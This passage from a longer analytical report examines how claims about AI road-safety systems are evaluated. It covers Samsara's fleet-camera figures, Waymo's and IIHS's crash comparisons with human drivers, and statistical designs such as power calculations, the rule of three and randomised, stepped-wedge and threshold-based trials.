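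Suppose the switch adds 20% to the count of serious injuries in one police area, while AI cameras there cut serious injuries from 100 to 85. The records will show 102, and the cameras will seem to have failed. If only the comparison area switches, its count will rise from 100 to 120 while the camera area's count stays at 100, and cameras that had no effect will seem to have cut serious injuries by 17%.

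The Department publishes adjusted figures that estimate what every force would have recorded with the new method. An evaluator can also count slight and serious injuries together, since the switch only moved people from one category to the other. West Midlands Police switched in November 2015, so a future evaluation of cameras there could use data from any later years without adjustment. Differences in recording are a larger problem when comparing robotaxis with human drivers, who leave many minor crashes unreported.

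AI systems change how they record incidents more often than police forces do. In 2022 Bellevue tested a lidar system by comparing five days without it in July to five days with it in October. Incidents involving cyclists "dropped to zero" from 16, and pedestrian incidents fell by 87.5%, according to Government Fleet. A sensor that only monitors a junction can't prevent incidents, so unless the system also controlled the signals, the new equipment was probably just counting differently. A city official praised the lidar company for reducing the data to "only those issues that are most relevant". The drop in cyclist incidents may also be partly because fewer people cycle in October.

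### Samsara's 75%

Samsara's rounded figure of 73% applies to fleets of at least 175 vehicles that used cameras facing both the road and the driver, in-cab alerts and coaching. The 37% fall is for the wider group of 2,600 fleets of that size. Samsara doesn't say how many of them used every feature. It stated the conditions in a presentation to New Mexico legislators in November 2025, but in a January 2026 press release it attributed the 73%, with an asterisk, to "organizations using Samsara".

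#### Which fleets are in the sample

The sample is fleets that first bought Samsara's software between 2022 and 2025. Samsara tracked their results from January 2023 to June 2025, which is exactly 30 months, so few fleets can have both their first and thirtieth months in that period.

| First full month on the platform | Month 1 in the tracked period | Month 30 in the tracked period |
|---|---|---|
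| During 2022 | No | Yes |
| January 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| February 2023 to June 2025 | Yes | No |

If Samsara followed its stated dates, the 73% fall is mostly a comparison of later customers in their first month with earlier customers in their thirtieth. Differences between these groups would look like an effect of the product. Such differences can be large. In Samsara's own figures, crash rates in mining, oil and gas are about three times those in transport and warehousing. If all the later customers were in mining and all the earlier ones in transport, the crash rate would seem to fall by 67% with no change in any fleet. The real mix can't have shifted that far, but a smaller shift could account for part of the fall. Samsara could settle this by publishing the result for fleets present in both months.

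Samsara also doesn't say what happened to fleets that cancelled. Suppose half of 100 equal-sized fleets have 2 crashes per million miles, half have 6, and no fleet's rate changes. If half of the high-crash fleets leave, the average falls 17%, from 4 to 3.3. Losing customers could therefore inflate Samsara's figure but is unlikely to explain most of it.

#### Fleets that bought after a bad year

Samsara's baseline is a firm's first full month on the platform. If a firm bought cameras after an unlucky year, the bad luck should have ended by then, so such firms are a smaller problem here. A real but temporary problem, such as an intake of inexperienced drivers, could still be fading during that month. The baseline may also hide some of the benefit if drivers became more careful as soon as the cameras arrived.

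#### What counts as a crash

The report doesn't define a crash. According to a Samsara help page, the company's product automatically flags one when the device in the vehicle measures more than 2 g, twice the acceleration due to gravity. Low-speed impacts can fall below this threshold, and hitting a pothole or kicking the device can exceed it. Customers can add minor collisions by hand.

The threshold is the same for every type of vehicle, although a heavy lorry slows down much less than a car when the two collide. If a lorry hits a car one-twentieth of its weight and the car undergoes 20 g, the lorry undergoes about 1 g. Serious crashes can therefore go unflagged, and a fleet that moves to heavier vehicles could record fewer crashes.

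False alarms may be most common in the first month, before badly fitted devices are corrected. Suppose that month's record has 50 real crashes and 50 false alarms, and better fitting and filtering later cut the false alarms to 5 a month. If real crashes fall by 20%, to 40, the recorded total falls by 55%, from 100 to 45. Whether something like this happened at Samsara depends on whether its analysts used the automatic flags and how they filtered them.

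The number of harsh events is even easier to change, because customers can adjust how sensitive detection is or turn it off. Fleets with at least 500 vehicles can also pay for a Samsara service whose reviewers dismiss less relevant events, so managers see fewer of them. Fleets of that size reported the larger fall in harsh events, 84% against 69%, though Samsara doesn't say whether its figures leave out dismissed events. Crash alerts bypass these reviewers, so the service can't explain the fall in crashes.

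#### Who chose every feature

Crash rates fell by 19% in fleets with only road-facing cameras, by 39% with cameras facing both ways and by 73% with every feature. One would expect this pattern if each feature prevented crashes, but also if the managers most determined to cut crashes bought the most features, since they would also train drivers better and dismiss the worst ones.

Samsara's figures for federal safety scores show how much selection can matter. The US regulator ranks trucking firms against their peers using inspections, crash reports and investigations. Samsara compared its customers' scores from before and after they joined, but reports the change only for "improving customers", whose average will always show an improvement. The largest gain, 83%, was for drugs and alcohol. The gain for unsafe driving, which cameras should affect much more, was 43%.

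## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Unlike a road junction, a new fleet of driverless cars has no earlier crash record to compare with. Researchers therefore use a human benchmark, which is their estimate of the crash rate for human drivers under the conditions in which the driverless cars drove. If the benchmark is twice as high as it should be, a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers will appear to halve the number of crashes.

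Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage and other operators do not.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate a human crash rate for each area by dividing the crashes in state records, which are compiled from police reports, by official estimates of how many miles people drive. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the types of road its cars use, and leave out freeways.

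A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a fleet's record lists each of its own cars that crashed. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's record with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look nearly 80% more dangerous than it is. Scanlon and colleagues cite several published studies that made this mistake.

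The researchers then give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. Finally, they divide the police figure by 0.68 to account for crashes not reported to the police. The US regulator estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own.

In San Francisco, the human benchmark is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles after correction for unreported crashes, compared with about 4.6 in the police records. Over the 82.4 million miles Waymo has driven there, human drivers would have had about 553 such crashes at the corrected rate. Waymo had about 55, or 90% fewer. Without the correction, the reduction would be 85%.

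Waymo does not adjust its human benchmark for unreported crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Any such crashes are missing from the benchmark, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo's crash data come from its reports to the regulator. The researchers leave out cases where nothing touched the Waymo car or where it was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either. If a Waymo car's behaviour causes two other cars to collide, the crash isn't counted for Waymo, just as it wouldn't be counted for a human driver who did the same.

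### Waymo's results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano of Waymo and colleagues, is the main peer-reviewed study. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Crashes involving any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment were all significantly less frequent than in the human benchmark. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

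Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
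| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All injury crashes, including other types | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Chance has little effect on the total: allowing for random variation in the 183 crashes, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. The reduction was similar over the roughly 51 million miles Waymo added between April and June 2026, nearly as many as the whole peer-reviewed study covered. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes against 161 expected, a reduction of 83%.

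The figures for serious injuries are based on far fewer crashes. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 170 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer over 220 million miles, and its safety page now gives 95%. Judging from these percentages, the actual number of crashes seems to have stayed at three. The percentage rose because the expected number grew from about 39 to 50 and then to 58.

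Even if the benchmark is exact, the estimated 94% reduction (47 fewer crashes) is compatible with a true reduction of roughly 82% to 99% because of chance alone. One more driverless-car crash would have lowered the estimate to 92%.

The count of three may also rise, because Waymo puts a crash in this category only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then.

Figures for single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had no such crashes about 15% of the time.

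### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, whereas Waymo raised the human crash rate.

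IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis of crash reports that Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and other companies filed with the regulator from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes.

The researchers then read the description of each crash. They always counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag had deployed, but not if somebody had complained of pain but left the scene. They judged 22% of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies.

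The study gives no crash rate for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver and the rest under human supervision. The driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so they crashed 1.28 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

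Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a range of 60% to 76% from chance variation in the 64 crashes. Its cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

### Why 68% and 82% can both be right

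IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and Waymo reports 82% fewer, although they handled unreported crashes in opposite ways. The 68% figure is lower because it also includes crashes that only damaged vehicles. Minor crashes probably fall less because in many of them another driver bumps into a Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

Unreported human crashes also still bias the 68% figure against Waymo, because IIHS's human data include only crashes that drivers reported. IIHS says that around half of all crashes go unreported. If the true human rate were twice the recorded one, the reduction would be 84%. That is an upper limit, because many unreported crashes are the minor kind that IIHS had already removed from Waymo's data.

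The difference varies sharply between cities.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The Austin figure from IIHS means little, because Waymo had only just started there. If it were based on two crashes, the 95% interval would run from 87% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

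The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police data systematically leave out many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers in the state look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is also in California, and Waymo's advantage there is 71%, so under-recording explains the San Francisco result only if it is much worse in San Francisco than in Los Angeles.

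Where the cars drove could also matter. If IIHS used the county's average crash rate, correcting for the 30% higher rate where Waymo mostly drives would raise the 35% reduction to about 50%. That would still leave a large difference between the reductions in minor crashes and injury crashes in the city.

Waymo's overall result depends heavily on San Francisco, which has 30% of its miles but more than half of its expected injury crashes. If the benchmark there were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 76% instead of 82%.

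The studies also cover different years. More than four-fifths of Waymo's 271 million miles came after the period IIHS studied, so the newer figures mostly reflect later software and driving in more places.

In June 2025 Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its safety page, citing gaps in California's data. The reason is sound, and the results stayed available in a downloadable file. But the change also removed from the page an outcome on which Waymo's advantage is smaller. According to Jang's paper on insurance pricing, Waymo's researchers had found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles.

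Together, the two sources are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had around 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver in the same areas. They also support a reduction in crashes of all severities, but its size is less certain.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data don't depend on whether people report a crash to the police. When a driver damages someone else's car or injures someone, the other party can claim against that driver's liability insurance. These claims are also a closer measure of responsibility than Waymo's crash figures, which include every crash regardless of fault.

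Waymo studied insurance claims with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and no injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Jang reports these as reductions of 88% and 92%.

These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between 77% and 95% for property damage and between 71% and 99% for injuries.

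The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety features than the average car. Waymo's advantage shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. The age of human-driven cars therefore seems to explain little of the gap, unlike in Tesla's comparisons.

Claims against Waymo could fall further than its crashes, because its cars record every collision in detail, which may discourage people from making doubtful claims. That could explain some of the difference from the 68%, but it could hardly explain the drop from 75 claims to 9.

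### Types of crash, without mileage

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, asked whether driverless cars have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. Answering this doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can cover every operator.

Jang identified 2,450 separate incidents from 2021 to 2026 in 3,773 filings. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the companies' descriptions into the categories used in the regulator's national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison with human drivers covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, the years for which that sample exists. To deal with unequal reporting, Jang repeated the analysis with several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

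Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

A driverless fleet can have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than human drivers without having fewer crashes overall. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes over some distance, and 10 of them (25%) are single-vehicle. Over the same distance, one fleet has 20 crashes, 2 of them single-vehicle, and another has 100, 10 of them single-vehicle. The share is 10% for both fleets, but the first has half as many crashes as human drivers and the second has two and a half times as many.

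The shares can still be used to check studies that do have mileage. IIHS found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall, so the single-vehicle share should be 0.15/0.32 = 0.47 times the share for human drivers. This ratio is within Jang's range.

Rear-end crashes allow a similar check. In the human data, equal numbers of vehicles strike and are struck. For driverless cars, Jang found 0.12 striking cars for every one that was struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). IIHS's reductions of 91% for striking and 40% for being struck imply a ratio of 0.09/0.60 = 0.15. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies use the same federal reports, so comparing them can't reveal errors in those reports.

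A low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them. The 40% reduction in IIHS's study counts against this, because a car that often surprised the drivers behind it should have more of these crashes than a human driver.

The language model is a weak point in the study. It classified the crash type correctly in 74% of the cases Jang could check, which included no turns across another vehicle's path. It also identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where it was, apparently because its output followed the companies' framing of events. Jang therefore took the rear-end figures from the structured part of the reports.

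Jang also found two traps in the federal data:

- Waymo enters "None" as the driver type for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.
- Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159. Operators collect a car that can't continue on its own even if the damage is slight, so counting tows makes driverless crashes look more severe than they are.

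### How far the benchmark could be wrong

Empty driverless cars complicate the comparison with human drivers because they have nobody inside to injure. About 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data happened with nobody in the car. Among the 167 driverless crashes Jang used to study severity, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. Jang attributes about 42% of the difference in severity to empty cars.

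Waymo acknowledges that empty cars explain part of the benefit, but says that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good argument because most of the reduction in airbag crashes can't come from empty seats.

The year of the human data matters too. Waymo labelled its data files for September 2025 "2022benchmark", which suggests it was comparing driving up to 2025 with human crash rates from 2022. Waymo's June 2026 statement refers to human drivers "over the same period", so the method may have changed since. If injury crashes per mile have fallen by 18% since 2022, as road deaths per mile have, a 2022 benchmark would now be too high.

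The table tests Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes against each of these doubts.

| Assumption | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own figures | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Human rates 18% lower than the benchmark | 840 | 183 | 78% |
| Human drivers report every injury crash | 697 | 183 | 74% |
| Every Waymo car had passengers | 1,024 | 285 | 72% |
| All three | 571 | 285 | 50% |

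The last row is deliberately harsh on Waymo because it assumes that human drivers report every injury crash, which they don't. Even so, Waymo's cars have half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change the present situation, and that nobody has reliable figures for the miles people drive sober and attentive. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, accept that people can reasonably expect a driverless car to do at least as well as an unimpaired driver. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, the reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. Under the harsh assumptions in the last row, there would be no reduction.

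Ride-hailing drivers may be a better comparison because they do the same job as Waymo's cars. Waymo says no public data on these drivers' crashes and miles cover a wide range of outcomes. But Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found some data on human ride-hailing in San Francisco. They compared it with data on automated cars that had a safety driver and on driverless cars, which had covered about a million miles for Waymo and about three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

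The rates in their table range from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, about 3 to 16 times the 4.06 that IIHS calculated for human drivers from police reports. These crashes evidently include many very minor ones, so the results depend heavily on what each company recorded. The data also date from when Waymo had driven less than 1% of its present total.

Crashing less per mile is also different from preventing crashes. Waymo (2026) described the 841 fewer injury crashes as "prevented", which assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every one of Waymo's miles. But some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars drive empty between trips.

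If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would drive two miles for every passenger mile, and the reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile would be 64%. Human ride-hailing drivers also drive without passengers between trips, so counting empty miles would shrink the reduction less in a comparison with them.

Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. By its own figures, the threshold is much higher. One human-driven mile carries the same risk of an injury crash as 5.6 Waymo miles, so each human-driven mile replaced would have to lead to more than 5.6 Waymo miles for injury crashes to increase.

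Some gaps in the benchmark can bias the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so they don't allow an adjustment for time of day. If Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving at night, the benchmark crash rate is too low.

### Company data and independent checks

Waymo's own staff did most of the research on its cars, using data that Waymo supplied. The company points out that journals reviewed its main papers and that anyone can download its crash lists and mileage. The researchers also published the basic benchmark in 2024, when the cars had driven less than a fifth of the miles they have now driven, so they could not have adjusted it to suit later results, although they have refined the method since.

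The IIHS study is the best evidence against this objection, but it isn't fully independent. Its mileage data came from Waymo, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions that the researchers judged. Two of its three researchers, Teoh and Kidd, had also worked with Waymo staff on the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for such studies.

The researchers' judgement of what counts as reportable affects the result:

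- Jang's version of the rule classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, against IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 79, the 68% reduction would become 61%.
- According to Jang, the police were involved in about 16% of the crashes that IIHS judged not reportable. Adding all of those would lower the reduction to about 50%. This probably goes too far, since a company with a driverless car in the road may call the police more readily than a driver would.

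The descriptions can also leave out important facts. In Jang's data, 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment looked unreportable from the description alone, because it never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues say their method of reading each description is unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

Missing mileage is a more serious gap. Companies other than Waymo accounted for 70 of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged reportable, but without their mileage we can't tell whether their cars are safer than human drivers. An operator with poor results has little reason to publish its miles voluntarily, so the published results may be better than those of driverless cars in general. The evidence for Waymo can't support a claim about another company's software.

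The regulator changed its reporting rules in June 2025, which makes comparisons of minor crashes harder. Companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, or if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Before that, they had to report crashes with any damage. Waymo has stopped comparing crashes of every severity with human drivers, because no human data follow the same rule. A fall in the number of minor crashes reported after June 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of improved safety. The change does not affect comparisons of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

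### Roads and deaths not yet covered

Quartz (2026) reports two limits noted by analysts: the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Quartz also describes the human drivers in Waymo's comparison as travelling "identical routes", but the benchmark covers the same areas, not the same trips.

Driving only on mapped city streets limits how far the results apply, but it doesn't bias the comparison, because the human rates also come from city streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and none of its cities has much snow.

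Deaths are the larger gap in the evidence. Waymo includes them in its serious-injury category but doesn't compare them separately with those of human drivers, because its cars haven't driven far enough. At the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

As indirect evidence, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that the software would prevent many deaths that human drivers cause. But the simulation included only crashes that humans had already had, so it can't show whether the software would cause new kinds of fatal crashes.

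The fall in injuries also makes a fall in deaths likely, since speeding and drink-driving cause many fatal crashes and Waymo's cars do neither. But fewer injuries don't rule out a rare fault with severe consequences. A fault that killed someone once every 300 million miles would cause deaths at more than a quarter of the national rate, and there would be about a 40% chance that it had not yet killed anyone.

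## Planning an evaluation before the system is switched on

Many of the problems described so far arise because evaluators start after somebody else has chosen the sites, the period and the data. An evaluator who starts earlier can avoid several of these problems and check whether the study will contain enough accidents to answer the question.

### How many accidents a study needs

Suppose the chosen sites would have μ accidents over some period without the system, and rμ over an equally long period with it. If the system cuts accidents by 20%, r is 0.8. The difference between the two counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(μ + rμ).

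If the system does nothing, evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of finding a change anyway, so they disregard differences smaller than 1.96 standard deviations. If it works, they want an 80% chance of noticing, which statisticians call 80% power. For that, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the limit. So (1 − r)μ must be 2.8 standard deviations, which gives

μ = 7.84 · (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

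| Reduction to detect | Accidents needed in the earlier period | Junctions needed, at 4 accidents a year, for one year before and one after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 12 |
| 30% | 148 | 37 |
| 20% | 353 | 88 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 372 |
| 5% | 6,115 | 1,529 |

A study needs more than four times as many accidents to detect an effect half as large. At a single junction with four accidents a year, detecting a 20% cut would take 88 years of records from before the system was switched on and 88 years from after. To detect the 17% reduction that Waycare announced for Las Vegas, a study would need about 500 crashes in the period before the system was switched on.

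A comparison group raises these numbers, because its accidents vary by chance too. The 353 becomes about 670 if the comparison group has as many accidents as the treated sites, but only about 390 if it has ten times as many. *Evaluating Road Safety Infrastructure Interventions*, a manual from the World Road Association (PIARC), recommends a comparison area with more than ten times as many accidents as the treated sites.

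Statistically significant results from studies that are too small also tend to overstate the effect. Suppose a system really cuts accidents by 10%, and the evaluator has about 100 accidents from the earlier period. Only a fall of about 26% or more would be statistically significant, and that would happen about one time in ten. Any significant reduction the study reported would therefore be at least two and a half times the true one.

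The same arithmetic makes it risky to judge sites one by one. *Locating and evaluating fixed safety cameras in South Australia*, a report from the Australian road-safety research centre CASR, points out that some sites will look worse after a camera arrives even if every camera works. If a camera cuts expected accidents from 10 to 8 at every site, more than a quarter of the sites will still record more accidents than before. CASR concludes that there is no definitive way to find failing cameras.

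### When there are no deaths to count

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may not have had any. Zero deaths is still evidence of a low death rate, and it is stronger the more miles the fleet has driven. If a fleet averages λ deaths per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So if a fleet has had no deaths in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

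Scanlon and colleagues give the American rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is below the human average, a fleet would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles with no deaths, 395 million with one, or 525 million with two. Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough only if there had been no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was below the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could show an injury rate below the human average after about 4 million miles without an injury.

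Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The estimate requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. That conclusion still holds for deaths, but a company already carrying passengers collects miles much faster than a test fleet.

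Another well-known RAND figure is 5 billion miles, the distance needed to show that a fleet has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet that was truly 20% better would pass this test only about half of the time, and an 80% chance of passing would take about 11 billion miles. These distances are long because the assumed advantage is small. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile would have about an 87% chance of being shown to be better than the human average within 525 million miles.

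*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a different test for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues object that RAND's fatality rate for human drivers counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Counting vehicles would probably raise that rate and shorten the required test distances somewhat.

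### Letting chance choose the sites

The surest way to remove the effects of site selection is to list every eligible site and choose at random which ones get the system. Both groups will then regress to the mean by the same amount on average, and any change in traffic, weather or police recording will affect both.

*Wildlife warning reflectors do not mitigate wildlife–vehicle collisions on roads* (Benten, Hothorn and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in central Germany of reflectors on roadside posts, meant to scare deer away by redirecting light from headlights. The researchers used police records of earlier collisions to choose 151 stretches of road, each about 2 km long. They randomly assigned 75 to have reflectors in the first year only and the other 76 to have them in the second year only.

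The police recorded 1,984 collisions with animals over the two years, 999 with reflectors in place and 985 without. The estimated ratio was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.12. Earlier before-after studies had sometimes found that reflectors worked.

A trial that finds no significant effect often leaves open whether the measure is useless or the trial was too small. To avoid this, Benten and colleagues decided before they started that a reduction of 10% or less would not be worthwhile, and they planned the number of sites to give 80% power. Their interval excluded any reduction of more than 8%, so they could conclude that the reflectors do not achieve a useful reduction. Even with nearly 2,000 collisions, that limit was only two percentage points below their threshold.

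Switching the treatment on and off at the same site works only if the effect stops when the treatment does. Benten and colleagues checked for a lasting effect and found no sign of one. Drivers who have learned to slow down at an AI camera may keep doing so for months after it is removed, so a trial of cameras should leave them in place.

With in-vehicle systems, an evaluator can randomly choose which vehicles get the system. *Impact of passenger engagement through road safety bus stickers* describes a planned trial in Zambia in which the road safety agency would put stickers only in buses with odd-numbered licence plates. The trial was to have about 1,060 buses in each group and use insurance claims as its record of crashes. Plate numbers aren't quite random, because anyone can tell in advance which group a bus will be in, but nobody assigned them with crash risk in mind. A haulage firm could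 allocate in-cab cameras the same way, but it would need to keep drivers in the same lorries or randomise by driver or depot instead.

### Drawing lots for the order

A city that intends to put cameras everywhere can still choose at random the order in which sites get them. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *Evaluation of an interactive program for preventing adverse drug events* describes one with eight groups of family doctors. No group uses the programme for the first three months, then two randomly chosen groups start in each of the next four three-month periods. Each group is therefore a comparison group until it starts the programme. Because more groups use the programme as time passes, researchers have to separate its effect from the general trend, which they can do by comparing groups within the same period.

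Road authorities already install equipment in stages. New York added about 2,000 speed cameras over nine years, and the Chinese city's police installed theirs over several years. But officials chose the order, so researchers had to argue that it was unrelated to accidents. Officials could have drawn lots among the sites approved for each year, which would have made that argument unnecessary with almost no extra work or expense.

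Systems that are easy to turn on and off can be evaluated by switching them on a fixed timetable. Texas displays the number of road deaths on electronic signs for one week each month. Upworthy Science's *How Roadside Safety Signs Backfire* reports on a study of seven years of data from 880 sign locations. Crashes within three miles of the signs were 1.52% more frequent when the messages were showing than at the same places in the same month of years without them. Because the timetable was fixed, officials were not showing the messages in response to a week with many crashes. Detecting a change as small as 1.5% takes nearly 70,000 crashes in each period, so only a programme on the scale of a state could detect it.

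A version of this design could have measured what the software contributed to the Nevada patrols. Each morning, a random draw would decide whether officers went to the places the software recommended or to places they chose themselves. Comparing all crashes on the corridors on the two kinds of day would show whether the software's recommendations led to fewer crashes than the officers' own choices. The follow-up trial compared periods with and without patrols, so it could not show this.

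### Choosing by a published threshold

An authority that insists on treating the most dangerous sites can publish a danger threshold for treatment and stick to it. Evaluators can then compare sites just above the threshold with sites just below it, a method economists call regression discontinuity design.

Suppose the authority treats every one of the 1,000 unchanging junctions that recorded six or more accidents. Without treatment, junctions that recorded four, five, six and seven accidents would average 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 in the next period. These averages rise steadily, with no jump at the threshold. If a system cuts accidents by 20%, junctions with six accidents will average 3.2 instead of 4, below the 3.5 for those with five. Regression to the mean cannot produce this break in the trend, so the evaluator can use it to estimate the system's effect.

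This design wastes much of the data. Only 27 of the 1,000 junctions have exactly six accidents, and without treatment they would have about 109 in total in the next period, fewer than the 353 needed to detect a 20% cut. Using junctions further from the threshold helps, but then the result depends on fitting the trend line correctly. The design also fails if officials make exceptions or adjust records to get a favoured site over the threshold.

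Britain had a published threshold for installing speed cameras, but officials also installed them at sites that did not meet it. *The Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Speed Cameras on Road Safety* compares the two groups of camera sites to test whether the criteria were sensible. Cameras reduced injury collisions by 25.9% on average and worked better at the sites that met the criteria. The paper estimates the effect by matching camera sites with similar sites, not by comparing sites with and without cameras on either side of the threshold.

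Crash-prediction software suits the threshold design well. Even if patrols always go to the ten highest-scoring places, the tenth and eleventh will often have nearly the same score. Over a year, that gives hundreds of close comparisons, if the vendor keeps the scores.

Authorities that can neither assign the system to sites at random nor select sites by a strict threshold can limit regression to the mean by choosing sites on a long accident record. PIARC cites a study of two British counties in which regression to the mean reduced accidents at the chosen sites by 15% to 26% when the record covered one year, and by 5% to 11% when it covered three years.

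### Why there are so few experiments

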